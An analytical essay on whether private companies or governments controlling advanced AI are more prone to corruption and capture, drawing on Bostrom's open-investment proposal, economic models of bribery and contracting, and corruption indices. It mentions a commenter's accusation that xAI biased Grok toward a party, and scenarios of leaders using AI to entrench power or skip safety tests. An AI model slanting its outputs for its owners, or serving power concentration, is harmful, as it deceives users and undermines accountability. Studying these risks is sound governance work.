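# Corruption and capture risks in private and public control of transformative technology

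## The question and the terms it needs

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. Capture is a related failure, in which an authority that should restrain some interest comes to serve it instead. Both occur in governments and in private companies, and economists and scholars of public administration have studied them for decades, mostly in ordinary settings such as permit offices and family firms. Whether one sector is more prone to them than the other has become a practical question because of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, with large effects on the economy and national security. If one sector is easier to corrupt, that is a reason to leave control of such systems to the other.

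### The exchange over open investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed that companies should develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly another name for advanced AI), selling shares to investors worldwide and working under rules set by the host government. Rival proposals would give the job to a government programme like the Manhattan Project or to an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. When Bostrom's proposal appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong in August 2025, he described it as basically the status quo and said he did not have very high conviction in it.

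A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* thought that Bostrom had given too little room to the reasons people might dislike the status quo. Even where many people hold a company's shares, the commenter wrote, those with the power to direct it often gain more than the rest, including more influence. As an example, the commenter accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of biasing its chatbot Grok toward the US Republican party. The commenter added that the profit motive could also corrupt people, by selecting for those who act against the public interest or by persuading or coercing people to do so, and cited tobacco and fossil fuels as the classic cases.

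Bostrom granted that insiders may divert a company's resources to themselves. But government officials, university department heads and the heads of charities also misuse their office for personal or factional ends, so anyone who counts this danger against companies needs a reason to think it is worse there. The commenter asked whether corruption metrics could supply such a reason, ideally from papers that measure both sectors on the same scale. Bostrom doubted that the academic literature would help much. He thought the matter might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to lead AI companies, compared with those who would run a government programme in the United States or China over the coming years.

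His demand for a reason is fair, because if insiders misuse their office equally often everywhere, their misuse gives no reason to prefer one owner over another. But it meets only part of the objection, since a tobacco company can do enormous harm while all its managers serve the shareholders faithfully. When the commenter suggested restricting harmful ways of making a profit, Bostrom replied that his model allowed for it, since AI companies would remain subject to regulation, plausibly far more of it than other companies face. That reply holds only so long as the companies do not unduly influence the regulator. We can check whether the literature is as uninformative as he suspected, but it helps to settle first what to count.

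### Five kinds of failure

The most widely used definition of corruption, "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain", comes from the campaign group Transparency International (*What is corruption?*). U4's *Glossary* gives the everyday example of a clerk who issues identity cards only to people who pay him something on top of the official fee.

Whether private actors can be corrupt depends largely on the word "entrusted". U4 notes that the World Bank has used a narrower definition, the abuse of public office. Under that definition, a company employee who sells trade secrets to a competitor is not corrupt, so the choice of definition decides the comparison between the sectors before any evidence is considered. Some scholars defend the narrow definition because, they argue, a public setting is what separates corruption from theft. Dobson Phillips, Dávid-Barrett and Barrington reviewed 117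 definitions in *Defining Corruption in Context* and favoured a wider one, under which people can hold entrusted power in a company, a charity or a religious institution as well as in the state. The UN convention against corruption also supports the wider definition, since according to UNODC, the UN office that administers it, the convention applies the same operative language to bribery in the private sector. Only the wide definition works for comparing owners, so it makes no difference whether citizens, shareholders or an employer entrusted the power.

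If corruption is the abuse of entrusted power, it can be hard to say what counts as corruption in a private company. A founder and sole owner who puts his children on the board is guilty of nepotism, but Dobson Phillips and colleagues would not usually call him corrupt, because nobody entrusted the company to him. If the same company ran critical national infrastructure, they say, people might expect of him something like the propriety they expect of an official. AI companies with outside investors already hold power in trust for those investors. The case that they also hold it in trust for the public grows stronger as the economy becomes more dependent on their systems.

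Tunnelling occurs when insiders who control an organisation divert its assets or opportunities to themselves. The word first described the stripping of companies in the Czech Republic. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) applied it to controlling shareholders in Western Europe. In the paper's French case, the Peronnet family controlled an expanding company. Family members set up a second firm that they alone owned. This firm borrowed money, built a warehouse, leased it to the company and used the rent to repay the loan. A minority shareholder sued and lost. The court found a legitimate business purpose and did not consider whether the rent was fair. Much tunnelling is legal in this way, so conviction figures miss it. The paper covers only companies, but a minister who routes the contracts of a state-owned enterprise (a business that a government owns or controls) through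 his brother's firm is doing much the same thing.

Patronage is a political practice in which officials hand out jobs, contracts or favours in return for political support, as when a mayor fills the city's water department with people who worked on his campaign. An executive who promotes loyalists does something similar, but he seeks support inside the firm and no voter is involved, so studies of patronage will nearly always be studies of governments.

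Regulatory capture requires two organisations, the regulator and the regulated. Suppose that established airlines press their regulator to refuse licences to newcomers, the regulator complies year after year, and fares stay high. The industry's influence has led the regulator to serve the industry at the public's expense. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term only where the industry knowingly pushed regulation away from the public interest. This excludes cases where an industry benefits from a rule by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or because the rule also serves the public. They admit that such a strict definition will miss some real cases. In their view, even the American regulator that comes closest to meeting it, the now defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, is not quite a proven case.

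Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribes, threats and promises of a later job as corruption rather than capture, a distinction missing from many accusations of capture. On that account, an agency can end up serving an industry even if nobody in it has taken a bribe.

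In state capture, private interests shape a country's laws and policies to their own advantage, rather than influencing only a single regulator. For example, a few large companies might pay legislators to write them a tax exemption. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann described state capture in *Seize the state, seize the day*, which covers the economies emerging from communism, where some firms had shaped the rules in ways that did considerable harm to everyone else. Dávid-Barrett explains in *State capture and development* that they distinguished it from administrative corruption, in which someone improperly influences how officials apply an existing law. Kaufmann has since returned to the subject in R4D's *State Capture Matters*, with an index of 172 countries. He observes that scholars now count powerful officials among the possible captors, that the practice may break no law, and that advanced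 economies look relatively worse on state capture than on traditional measures of corruption.

### Gain in power as well as money

An official on a fixed salary who owns no shares can still profit from his office. For Dobson Phillips and colleagues, private gain includes status within a network, favours to be returned later, advantages for the official's party or group, and power accumulated by someone who enjoys exercising it. According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *What is corruption*, the beneficiary may be one official, a family or a much larger group.

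With advanced AI, power could easily matter more than money. The LessWrong commenter feared that the builders of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would influence it to favour themselves over other people, including their fellow shareholders. Elsewhere in the thread, somebody proposed that an AI company's first employees take a set salary and no stock, but worried that their power would still make them functionally wealthy. These opinions prove nothing about how such people behave, but they show that a definition of corruption confined to money would leave out abuses of power. That definition would also bias the comparison against private control, because it would cover an executive who enriches himself through the share price but not a minister who uses a government's AI to stay in office. The public-office wording, by contrast, biases the comparison against public control.

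Even the broad definition has gaps. Police officers who falsify evidence against a man they believe is guilty may gain nothing by it, and Dobson Phillips and colleagues concede that a strict reading of "private gain" would not cover them. A similar case would be the leaders of an AI project, in a ministry or a company, who skip safety tests because they sincerely believe their country must develop the technology first. The word "corruption" also does not fit power seized by force, because nobody entrusted that power to the person who seized it. A count of corruption might therefore leave out a group that had used AI to overthrow a state, even though the group would then be at its most dangerous.

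### Three questions in one

People who ask whether companies are more corrupt than governments may be asking any of three questions, and a study that answers one is often cited as evidence on another. In this comparison, a public body is any organisation that a government owns and runs, such as an agency, a national laboratory or a state-owned enterprise. A private company is one that no government controls, even if it is a listed company, meaning that its shares trade on a stock exchange.

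| Question | In a private company | In a public body |
|---|---|---|
| How often do insiders abuse the organisation? | An executive steers contracts to a firm that he secretly owns | An official sells permits |
| How often does the organisation harm outsiders? | A cigarette maker sells a product that kills its customers | A state-owned power station pollutes the town downwind |
| How often does it bend the body that oversees it? | A bank talks its regulator into looser rules | A secret programme misleads the legislators who fund it |

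The answer may not be the same each time. Owners who watch their managers closely should lose less to theft, but this scrutiny may also push the managers to sell a harmful product harder. A company could therefore suffer less from its insiders than a ministry does and still harm the public more. Harm to outsiders need not involve corruption. For Dobson Phillips and colleagues, a failure to act in the public interest is corrupt only if it results from someone abusing entrusted power for private gain.

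Influence over the overseer is especially important because oversight is the usual remedy for the other two problems. The evidence on it is also the most lopsided. Research on capture developed around businesses and their regulators, and Carpenter and Moss mostly focus on these cases, although they accept that a labour union, for instance, could capture a regulator too. Public bodies answer to legislators, auditors and courts, but few scholars would call it capture when a public body gains control over those overseers. A long list of captured regulators would therefore be of little use in comparing companies with public bodies.

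### Four ways to control advanced AI

Private companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, build the most capable AI systems today. Chinese developers are some months behind. In mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no national government running its own frontier AI project.

The arrangement closest to today's is regulated private companies. The company decides what to develop and whom to sell it to, but the government can block a product, impose safety standards, or stop work on more advanced models until the company meets those standards. Bostrom proposes a version in which shares are spread so widely that, by his figures, ownership would be less unequal worldwide than under an American state monopoly.

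Government contractors are also privately owned, but they depend on one customer. Bostrom points to American arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The US government typically has no direct stake in them, but it controls them by being their main buyer, granting security clearances, restricting what they may share with foreigners, placing its own staff in their plants and, if need be, requiring them to fill its orders first. The contractors also influence the government, and have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts.

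Under soft nationalisation, a government gains control over AI companies through contracts, rules, stakes or pressure, without taking full ownership. Bostrom describes several steps towards this: regular meetings with a task force of officials and technical experts, government representatives inside the company, a standing oversight board, or in the extreme case a public-private partnership. He thinks this could lead to a dual veto, in which an important step needs the consent of both the company and its government. The line between soft nationalisation and contracting is vague, but roughly, a government that hires a contractor controls what it buys, while one that has softly nationalised a company also has a say in what the company does for everyone else.

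A national AI project is one that a single government owns and directs. It has no outside shareholders, who might press for profit at the public's expense but would also have a motive and a legal right to object. Several governments could instead run a project jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours this, though it lists the concentration and abuse of power among the possible costs of centralising development. A project under one government runs the same risk and has no partner governments to object.

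## Listing the ways each kind of owner can be corrupted or captured

Under each of these arrangements, someone holds power they could misuse, and what they stand to gain or lose by misusing it depends partly on who owns the organisation. Economists have modelled these incentives since the 1970s. Their models cannot measure how much corruption there is, but they give some idea of what form to expect under each kind of owner, and therefore of what a fair comparison would have to count.

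### When pay and the threat of dismissal work

The simplest model goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* by Becker and Stigler (1974). Olken and Pande (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, set it out for a single official who must decide whether to take bribes. If he stays honest, he earns his wage, w. If he does not, he is gambling. With probability p his employer catches and fires him, and he earns v, the most he can get elsewhere. Otherwise he keeps his wage and the bribe, b, less d, the cost of dishonesty to him. On average corruption earns him pv + (1 − p)(w + b − d), and he turns corrupt when that exceeds w. With the terms rearranged, the condition is:

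w − v < ((1 − p)/p)(b − d)

The left side is what he loses if his employer catches him. The right side is his net gain from the bribe multiplied by the probability of getting away with it. d stands for something like conscience. *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as how much honesty norms matter to the officeholder.

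If a building inspector earns $60,000 a year and could earn $45,000 elsewhere, dismissal would cost him $15,000. Suppose he has a 20% chance of being caught, so his odds of escape are four to one, and being dishonest bothers him as much as losing $1,000. He will take a bribe if four times the amount left after subtracting that $1,000 exceeds $15,000. An offer of $4,000 will fail, because four times $3,000 is $12,000, but an offer of $6,000 will succeed, because four times $5,000 is $20,000. If the city audits enough to catch half of all offenders, the odds fall to one to one, and a builder would have to offer more than $16,000.

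Pay and detection therefore work together, and hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires provides some evidence of this. According to Olken and Pande, the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months of a crackdown on corruption. Higher pay for the buyers made no difference while audits were most intense, but it lowered prices later, when auditing had probably eased to a moderate level.

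If the gain is a billion dollars and the chance of detection is 20%, dismissal would have to cost the inspector $4 billion to keep him honest. Even at a 90% chance of detection, it would have to cost him about $111 million. If all he can lose is the $15,000, his chance of escape must be smaller than about one in 67,000. A well-paid executive is not much harder to corrupt. If he earns $12 million at an AI company and could earn $2 million elsewhere, the threat of losing $10 million will deter him only if the chance of detection is above 99%. Private companies can pay more than ministries, but neither can pay enough to make much difference when the gain is this large.

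Harsher punishment helps because, in the model, prison or confiscation lowers v, the official's payoff if caught, and can push it far below zero. But Olken and Pande assume for simplicity that the chance of detection does not depend on the size of the bribe. That looks doubtful when the gain is power, because someone who used advanced AI to gain control of the police or the courts would lower his own chance of punishment.

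The prospect of future gains can also restrain even dishonest people. In an Indian public works programme that Olken and Pande describe, officials stole less from one type of project once they expected to be able to steal more from another, apparently because they wanted to keep their posts. A gain so large that an official no longer needs the post removes that restraint too.

The remaining term, d, represents an official's own aversion to corruption. For a person who would not betray his office at any price, d is larger than any bribe b, and the condition for corruption never holds. But where corruption pays, Olken and Pande expect official jobs to attract people with a low d more than honest people, so a corrupt system may recruit the wrong staff and become harder to clean up. Control of advanced AI might attract such people to a company or to a ministry, and the model does not show which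 would be better at keeping them out.

A wage high enough to deter bribery is a windfall for the official, so Becker and Stigler suggested charging him an entry fee that he would earn back through his wages if he behaved. But Olken (2017) notes in *Corruption* that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire workers without cause. Shares that an executive forfeits on dismissal work somewhat like an entry fee, and a company can offer them more easily than a ministry can. They deter only conduct that would get him dismissed, though, and they may encourage decisions that raise the share price but harm outsiders.

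### What a contractor gains by cutting corners

The bribery model treats all employers alike. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) bring in ownership in *The Proper Scope of Government*, which examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. They argue that the choice would not matter if a contract could specify everything, because the government could demand the same service either way. Real contracts leave gaps, and whoever owns the facility decides what happens in them. Ownership therefore affects what people work on and how hard they work.

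A manager can put effort into cutting costs and improving quality. Cutting costs usually harms quality somewhat, in ways the contract does not forbid. Suppose a prison manager could save $100,000 by hiring cheaper guards, but this would cause extra violence, a harm that society would value at $90,000. A private contractor can do this without approval and keep the whole $100,000. A public manager needs approval from the government, which weighs the violence against the saving. The net gain is $10,000, and the manager receives at most half of it.

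Improving quality is different because the contractor has to persuade the government to pay for it. In the model they split the gain equally, so the contractor gets $50,000 from an improvement worth $100,000 after costs. The public manager gets that much only if the government can't use any of his idea without him. If half of its value would survive his departure, he gets $25,000.

Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs and i the effort spent on quality. Let c(e) be the saving, h(e) the harm that cost cutting does to quality, and g(i) the net gain from better quality. The fraction λ, between zero and one, is the part of an innovation's value that the government cannot obtain without the manager.

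| Whose choice | What it maximises |
|---|---|
| Best for society | c(e) − h(e) + g(i) − e − i |
| Private contractor | c(e) + ½g(i) − e − i |
| Public manager | (λ/2)[c(e) − h(e) + g(i)] − e − i |

The contractor's payoff leaves out h(e), the harm that cost-cutting does to quality, so he cuts costs too hard. He also invests too little in improving quality, though generally more than the public manager, who does too little cost-cutting and too little quality improvement. Costs are therefore always lower under the contractor, while quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues favour private provision for rubbish collection, where careless cost-cutting does little damage. They lean towards public provision for prisons, because cost-cutting there can do a great deal of damage and they see little room for innovation.

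A contractor can do all of this without corruption, while honouring his contract. But he may also interfere with the people who monitor him. Hart and colleagues describe an immigration detention centre in New Jersey run by a company called ESMOR, which had underbid a competitor partly by assuming lower wages. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. According to the immigration service's report, ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with the officials working on the premises, and had encouraged the service to reassign an officer who complained. The service had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

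The model also applies to regulated companies because, as Hart and colleagues point out, a regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. A regulated AI company would therefore have the same reason as a contractor to cut costs on anything the rules don't mention. But the model assumes that saving a dollar never does more than a dollar of harm, which fits AI badly. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that real cost-cutting could be worse. A company that skipped a safety test might save a few million dollars and expose other people to billions in losses. The larger harm would not weaken its incentive to skip the test, but it would strengthen the argument for public ownership, provided that public managers actually counted the harm.

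It is hard to say whether advanced AI more closely resembles weapons production or the armed forces. One argument for private weapons makers is that innovation is enormously important in weapons design and the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. But a private owner of nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid a huge sum, which is a reason to keep the armed forces public. A general could attempt the same, but a government that suspected him could fire him at once, whereas it would have to wait for a company to breach its contract, which might be too late. Building AI systems calls for innovation, as weapons design does, but once a country depends on them for its defence, their owner may be closer to a private army. That would be a reason to treat development and control separately, if they can be separated.

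### Politicians who bargain with firms

Hart and colleagues first model a government that wants whatever the public wants, then consider a politician who takes bribes. If he privatises a prison, the winning company can expect half the surplus from the later contract, so rival bidders will offer him bribes of up to that amount. A would-be public manager has no reason to offer a comparable bribe, because an official could replace him before he started, making the promise of the job worthless. The corrupt politician will therefore privatise even when public provision would be better, so the risk of corrupt procurement strengthens the case for public provision. Patronage instead strengthens the case for private provision, because a politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs and high wages can do so more easily on the public payroll and will keep services public that a contractor should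 run.

The argument about bribes depends on the politician losing his influence over a firm once he sells it. *The privatization-corruption relationship is nonlinear* (Berté, Demoury and colleagues, 2024) reviews a theory by Laffont and Meleu in which the politician compares the bribe he would get for selling with what he could extract by keeping control. When corruption is low, a small increase encourages privatisation, but when it is very high, politicians gain more by keeping the firm. Berté and colleagues found that pattern in telecommunications data from 103 countries. With advanced AI, politicians seem more likely to be tempted to keep control, since few bribes could match the value of controlling the system.

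Three years before the work on prisons, Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* modelled what happens when politicians keep asking favours of a firm, whoever owns it. In the model, a politician wants the firm to hire people it does not need, because they will support him. He can offer the firm subsidies from the treasury, and he and the manager can bribe each other.

Suppose that the unneeded workers would cost the firm $10 million and are worth $8 million to the politician. If the politician controls hiring, the manager can pay him $9 million to drop the demand, and both are better off. If the manager controls hiring, the politician would have to pay at least $10 million for something he values at $8 million, so he does not try. Either way, the firm does not hire the workers. If they were worth $12 million to the politician, the firm would hire them no matter who had control. So when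 the two can bribe each other freely, ownership and control affect who pays whom but not what the firm does. The outcome suits the manager and the politician, but the taxpayers who fund the subsidies are not part of the bargain.

Shleifer and Vishny recognise that unrestricted bribery is an extreme case. No court will enforce a corrupt agreement, so a politician can take the money and then repeat his demand. When Shleifer and Vishny rule out bribes, control does matter. Managers who control hiring employ fewer unneeded people but also extract larger subsidies.

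Private ownership combined with political control may be worse than plain state ownership. In a state firm, the politician has to find subsidies to pay for the extra workers he wants hired, which hurts him somewhat politically. In a private firm that he controls through regulation, he can make the shareholders pay. If bribes are possible, he collects larger bribes instead. Consistent with this, Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, report that firms with more state ownership paid less in bribes. But this does not show that state firms are free of corruption, because a politician who already controls a firm has less need for bribes from it.

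Soft nationalisation could produce this combination of private shareholders and political control. Officials might want favours other than jobs, such as a chatbot that is kind to the governing party or information about its opponents. Shleifer and Vishny see some protection in the fear of scandal, since a government cannot easily be seen to subsidise a highly profitable company and so has less to offer in return. But the government could reward the company with contracts instead.

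Under a dual veto, a company and a government must both consent to a step. Olken and Pande explain a relevant result from Shleifer and Vishny. An applicant who needs permits from two officials pays more in total bribes when they set their bribes independently than a single official would have charged. If either official can issue the permit, they undercut each other. A dual veto resembles the case with two permits. This is a nuisance for anyone with a harmless product, but it could be an advantage when somebody wants to buy consent to a dangerous step, because he must corrupt both the company and the government. The protection disappears if the two make a private deal with each other first.

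### How industries win favourable rules

Companies also want things from politicians. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people in ways no company can, and he listed four things an industry might want to use that power for: to obtain subsidies, to keep out new rivals, to hold back substitutes (butter makers would like to suppress margarine), and to fix prices.

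Industries seeking government support often prefer other benefits to cash. American oil import quotas raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year, though by Stigler's account $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. For the same reason, Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

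An industry can win this in a democracy, even though its customers have far more votes, partly because each customer loses little. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, and they could not have voted on it separately because elections bundle hundreds of issues together. A refiner with millions at stake will learn the details, hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, add that a small group of firms can also organise more easily than the public can.

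Critics think Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the regulated industry goes too far. Events in the following decade support them, as the United States deregulated airlines and trucking and imposed environmental rules that industry opposed. Stigler's statistical evidence was also thin, since a public-spirited regulator might have produced the same patterns. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 mathematical version of the theory, the regulator seeks the most political support from all sides, so consumers get something too.

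Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view that even rules that do good on balance can hold back competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks closed under the expensive rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Stigler had noticed that oil quotas favored small firms instead. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. He associated this pattern with industries that have many firms. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so compliance costs seem the greater worry there. A demanding safety test could prevent real harm and still protect the companies that can afford to pass it from smaller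 competitors.

Stigler's reasoning applies beyond private business. His examples of groups that obtained public money include universities and war veterans. Each taxpayer would have little reason to study the budget of a national AI project, but its staff, suppliers and host region would lose a great deal if it closed, so we should expect them to lobby much as an industry does.

Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from the officials who work for them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole were among the economists who later filled this gap. As Shleifer and Vishny summarise their work, the politician at the top means well but is poorly informed, which allows managers to capture the self-interested officials in between. Suppose a laboratory could do a job for $80 million but asks for $100 million, and the agency's engineers know the true cost but the legislators do not. The laboratory then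 has up to $20 million to buy the engineers' silence, perhaps through well-paid jobs later. The legislators could reward the engineers for speaking up, or find a second source of information.

Shleifer and Vishny doubt that ignorance explains most waste in state firms. Politicians knew that some British coal mines were inefficient and kept them open for the votes. But Shleifer and Vishny think this explanation suits new and uncertain projects such as research and development, and advanced AI is one. Its developers know more about an unreleased system than the officials who inspect it, and those officials know more than the legislature. Public ownership would not close these gaps, and secrecy in a national project could widen them.

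### Failure routes and their checks

Berté and colleagues describe a theory by Martimort and Straub in which privatisation changes the type of corruption as well as its amount. Under this theory, money from state firms goes to favoured groups at taxpayers' expense, while private firms use bribes to get higher prices and weaker competition at consumers' expense. A study would therefore understate corruption in private firms if it counted only stolen public funds, and in state firms if it counted only bribed regulators.

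Most checks depend on people who can themselves be corrupted. Olken and Pande warn that more monitoring may just move money from low-level officials to their auditors. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues advise against relying on public-sector culture to keep officials honest. They recommend audits, monitoring and recruitment on merit. The table applies these and other common checks to the four ways of controlling advanced AI.

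| Who is in control | How it can go wrong | Check meant to stop it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private company | Insiders divert assets to firms they own | Independent directors, outside audits, shareholder lawsuits | A dominant founder chooses the directors |
| Regulated private company | Managers skip precautions that no rule mentions | Safety rules and liability for harm | Nobody foresaw the risk, or the damage exceeds what the company can pay |
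| Regulated private company | The company wins rules that keep rivals out | Open rule-making, with rivals and consumer groups taking part | The public has little reason to follow the details |
| Government contractor | A bidder bribes officials for the contract | Competitive bidding | Only one or two firms can do the work |
| Government contractor | The contractor cuts quality and hides it | Inspectors on the premises | Managers tell staff not to talk to them |
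| Government contractor | The contractor threatens to withhold a vital system | A second supplier, or public ownership of the system | The government cannot run the system without the contractor's staff |
| Softly nationalised company | Officials demand political favours at the shareholders' expense | Published agreements and access to the courts | Officials classify the agreements as secret |
| Softly nationalised company | The company and officials trade favours | A dual veto, with oversight by the legislature | Both sides profit from the trade and keep quiet |
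| National AI project | Politicians give posts to supporters | Recruitment on merit | Political appointees rewrite the job requirements |
| National AI project | Staff sell access or steal the technology | Monitoring, audits and prosecution | The prize is worth more than any penalty, or the auditors take a share |
| National AI project | Managers mislead the legislators who fund them | Independent experts with security clearance | The experts depend on the project for information and future work |
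| National AI project | Leaders use the AI to stay in power | Courts, elections and divided control of the system | The AI gives the leaders power over the people meant to stop them |

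## Using corruption indices and bribery records

The commenter who challenged Bostrom asked for corruption metrics, and the best-known metrics rank countries. Since 1995 Transparency International has published an index that scores each country's public sector from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), based on the opinions of experts and businesspeople. Bribery prosecution records are another large source of evidence, and one study of them seems at first to be decisive evidence against public ownership.

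### How the Corruption Perceptions Index works

Transparency International takes the opinions from other organizations. For 2025 it combined 13 sources from 12 institutions, including development banks, risk consultancies and the World Economic Forum, which surveys business executives. Transparency International's methodology note lists the questions. In one source, experts assess whether ministers misappropriate public funds, and in another, executives grade the problem of corruption in the country where they work.

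The organisation puts the answers on one scale by comparing each country's grade with the source's average in 2012. Suppose a source with grades from 1 to 10 had an average of 5 that year and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. A country that now gets a 7 is one standard deviation above the average. The formula multiplies the number of standard deviations by 20 and adds 45, so this source contributes a score of 65. The country's final score is the plain average across its sources, and a country needs at least three sources to appear.

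In Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), Denmark scored highest, at 89, and Somalia and South Sudan scored lowest, at 9. The global average was 42, the lowest in more than a decade. The United States scored 64, its lowest score ever, behind the United Kingdom (70) and France (66). Transparency International U.S.'s *Transparency International Release Latest Corruption Perceptions Index* (2026) reports that the United States' score fell 12 points over ten years.

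Transparency International expressed concern about US actions against independent voices and judicial independence, but said that the score did not yet fully reflect the events of 2025. Such delays are normal, since one of the sources covers a period that ended in January 2024. Transparency International also criticised the US government for freezing and then weakening enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials. It raised this as a point "beyond the CPI findings", not as a cause of the record low, because the index does not measure foreign bribery.

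### The World Bank's indicator

The World Bank's Control of Corruption indicator measures perceptions of how far people use public power for private gain, including state capture. It is one of six governance indicators covering more than 200 economies. The Bank revised its method in December 2025, as Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain. The six indicators now draw on 35 sources. A statistical model treats each source as a noisy signal of the truth and gives more weight to sources with smaller errors. If σ² is the variance of a source's error, the weight of source k is:

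w(k) = (1/σ²(k)) / (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all sources)

Suppose that two sources rate a country, with error variances of 0.25 and 1. Their weights are 4/6 and 1/6, and the remaining 1/6 goes to the global average, which is zero here. If the first source puts the country one unit above average and the second puts it two units above, the estimate is 4/6 + 2/6 = 1. The model's margin of error is about 0.67 either way, with a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. The Bank then converts the estimate to a new scale from 0 to 100, where 0 and 100 represent imaginary countries with the worst and best possible ratings.

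The old method fixed the global average at zero every year, so the indicator could not show the whole world becoming more corrupt. The new method can show such a change, but Jiang and colleagues found no clear global trend in corruption since 1996.

The World Bank and Transparency International use many of the same sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. One exception is a survey of executives in Asia and the United States, which Transparency International still uses. The Bank dropped it in the revision because its designers meant it for studying individual countries in depth rather than comparing them.

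### Why neither index can rank the sectors

Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* lists private sector corruption among the things the index does not cover, and the World Bank's definition mentions only public power. An executive who steers his company's contracts to a firm he secretly owns affects neither score. We therefore can't use America's score of 64 to judge whether American companies are cleaner than the American government.

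Some corporate misconduct even lowers the government's score. The World Economic Forum, one of Transparency International's sources, asks executives how common it is for firms to pay bribes in connection with taxes, public contracts or court decisions. When a company bribes a judge, both are at fault, but only the state is scored. Another source, which covers 29 countries in Central Europe and the former Soviet Union, asks experts whether the economy is free of excessive state involvement. In those countries, state ownership can count as a sign of corruption regardless of how the state firms behave.

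Perceptions are also a poor guide to how much corruption there is. Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, tested them against physical evidence in 477 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. Engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken defined missing money as the gap between what the village claimed to have spent and what the road was estimated to have cost. A 10% increase in missing money raised the probability that a villager suspected any corruption by only 0.8%. Villagers could detect inflated prices, but officials stole mostly by inflating quantities, which villagers could not detect.

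Perceptions were sometimes misleading. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, yet less money was missing there. Olken suggests that these villagers trusted one another less and so attended more of the project's monitoring meetings, which may have discouraged theft.

Country experts may judge corruption better than villagers do, but Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, cite a study that found a similarly poor match across countries. Jiang and colleagues defend the use of perceptions because corruption often leaves no paper trail and governments find outside opinions harder to manipulate than official data. That is a fair reason to use perceptions when nothing better exists. Perceptions would be least reliable for a secret AI project, where few outsiders could tell whether the staff had needed all the chips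 they bought.

### Comparing governments

The indices are more useful for comparing the governments that might run or regulate an AI project. MCC, a US aid agency, makes a similar comparison between each country's Control of Corruption score and the median for countries with similar incomes. Countries choosing a host for a joint AI project could compare the candidates' scores, provided they checked the margins of error. Jiang and colleagues found clear differences between more than 60% of country pairs in 2024, but many pairs were too close to separate clearly.

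A government's low score counts against private control as well as public control. Regulated companies need an honest regulator and contractors need an honest buyer, and both would come from the same government that would otherwise run the project. The score perhaps counts most against the arrangement that gives officials the most power.

A national score also hides differences between institutions. The World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) warns that its indicators are often too coarse to guide particular reforms. The World Justice Project, whose data both indices use, rates the executive, the courts, the legislature, and the police and military separately. Those ratings would suit the question better, because the executive or the military would probably run a national AI project while the courts and the legislature tried to restrain it.

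### Who took the bribes and who paid them

Prosecutors' records cover acts rather than opinions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, analysed 427 foreign bribery cases in its *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014). Each case was a penalty imposed on one person or company between February 1999 and June 2014, so a single scheme could produce several cases. The table shows the main groups of officials that companies bribed or offered to bribe.

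| Recipient | Share of cases | Share of bribe money |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of state-owned enterprises | 27% | 80% |
| Customs officials | 11% | 1% |
| Health officials | 7% | 1% |
| Defence officials | 6% | 3% |
| Heads of state and ministers | 5% | 11% |

Foreign bribery laws cover only payments to public officials, and the OECD left out commercial bribery, in which a company pays another company's employee. Private recipients therefore could not have appeared in the table, however many bribes they took. The 80% is a share of what public officials received, so it does not show how public officials compare with private employees or whether state ownership breeds corruption.

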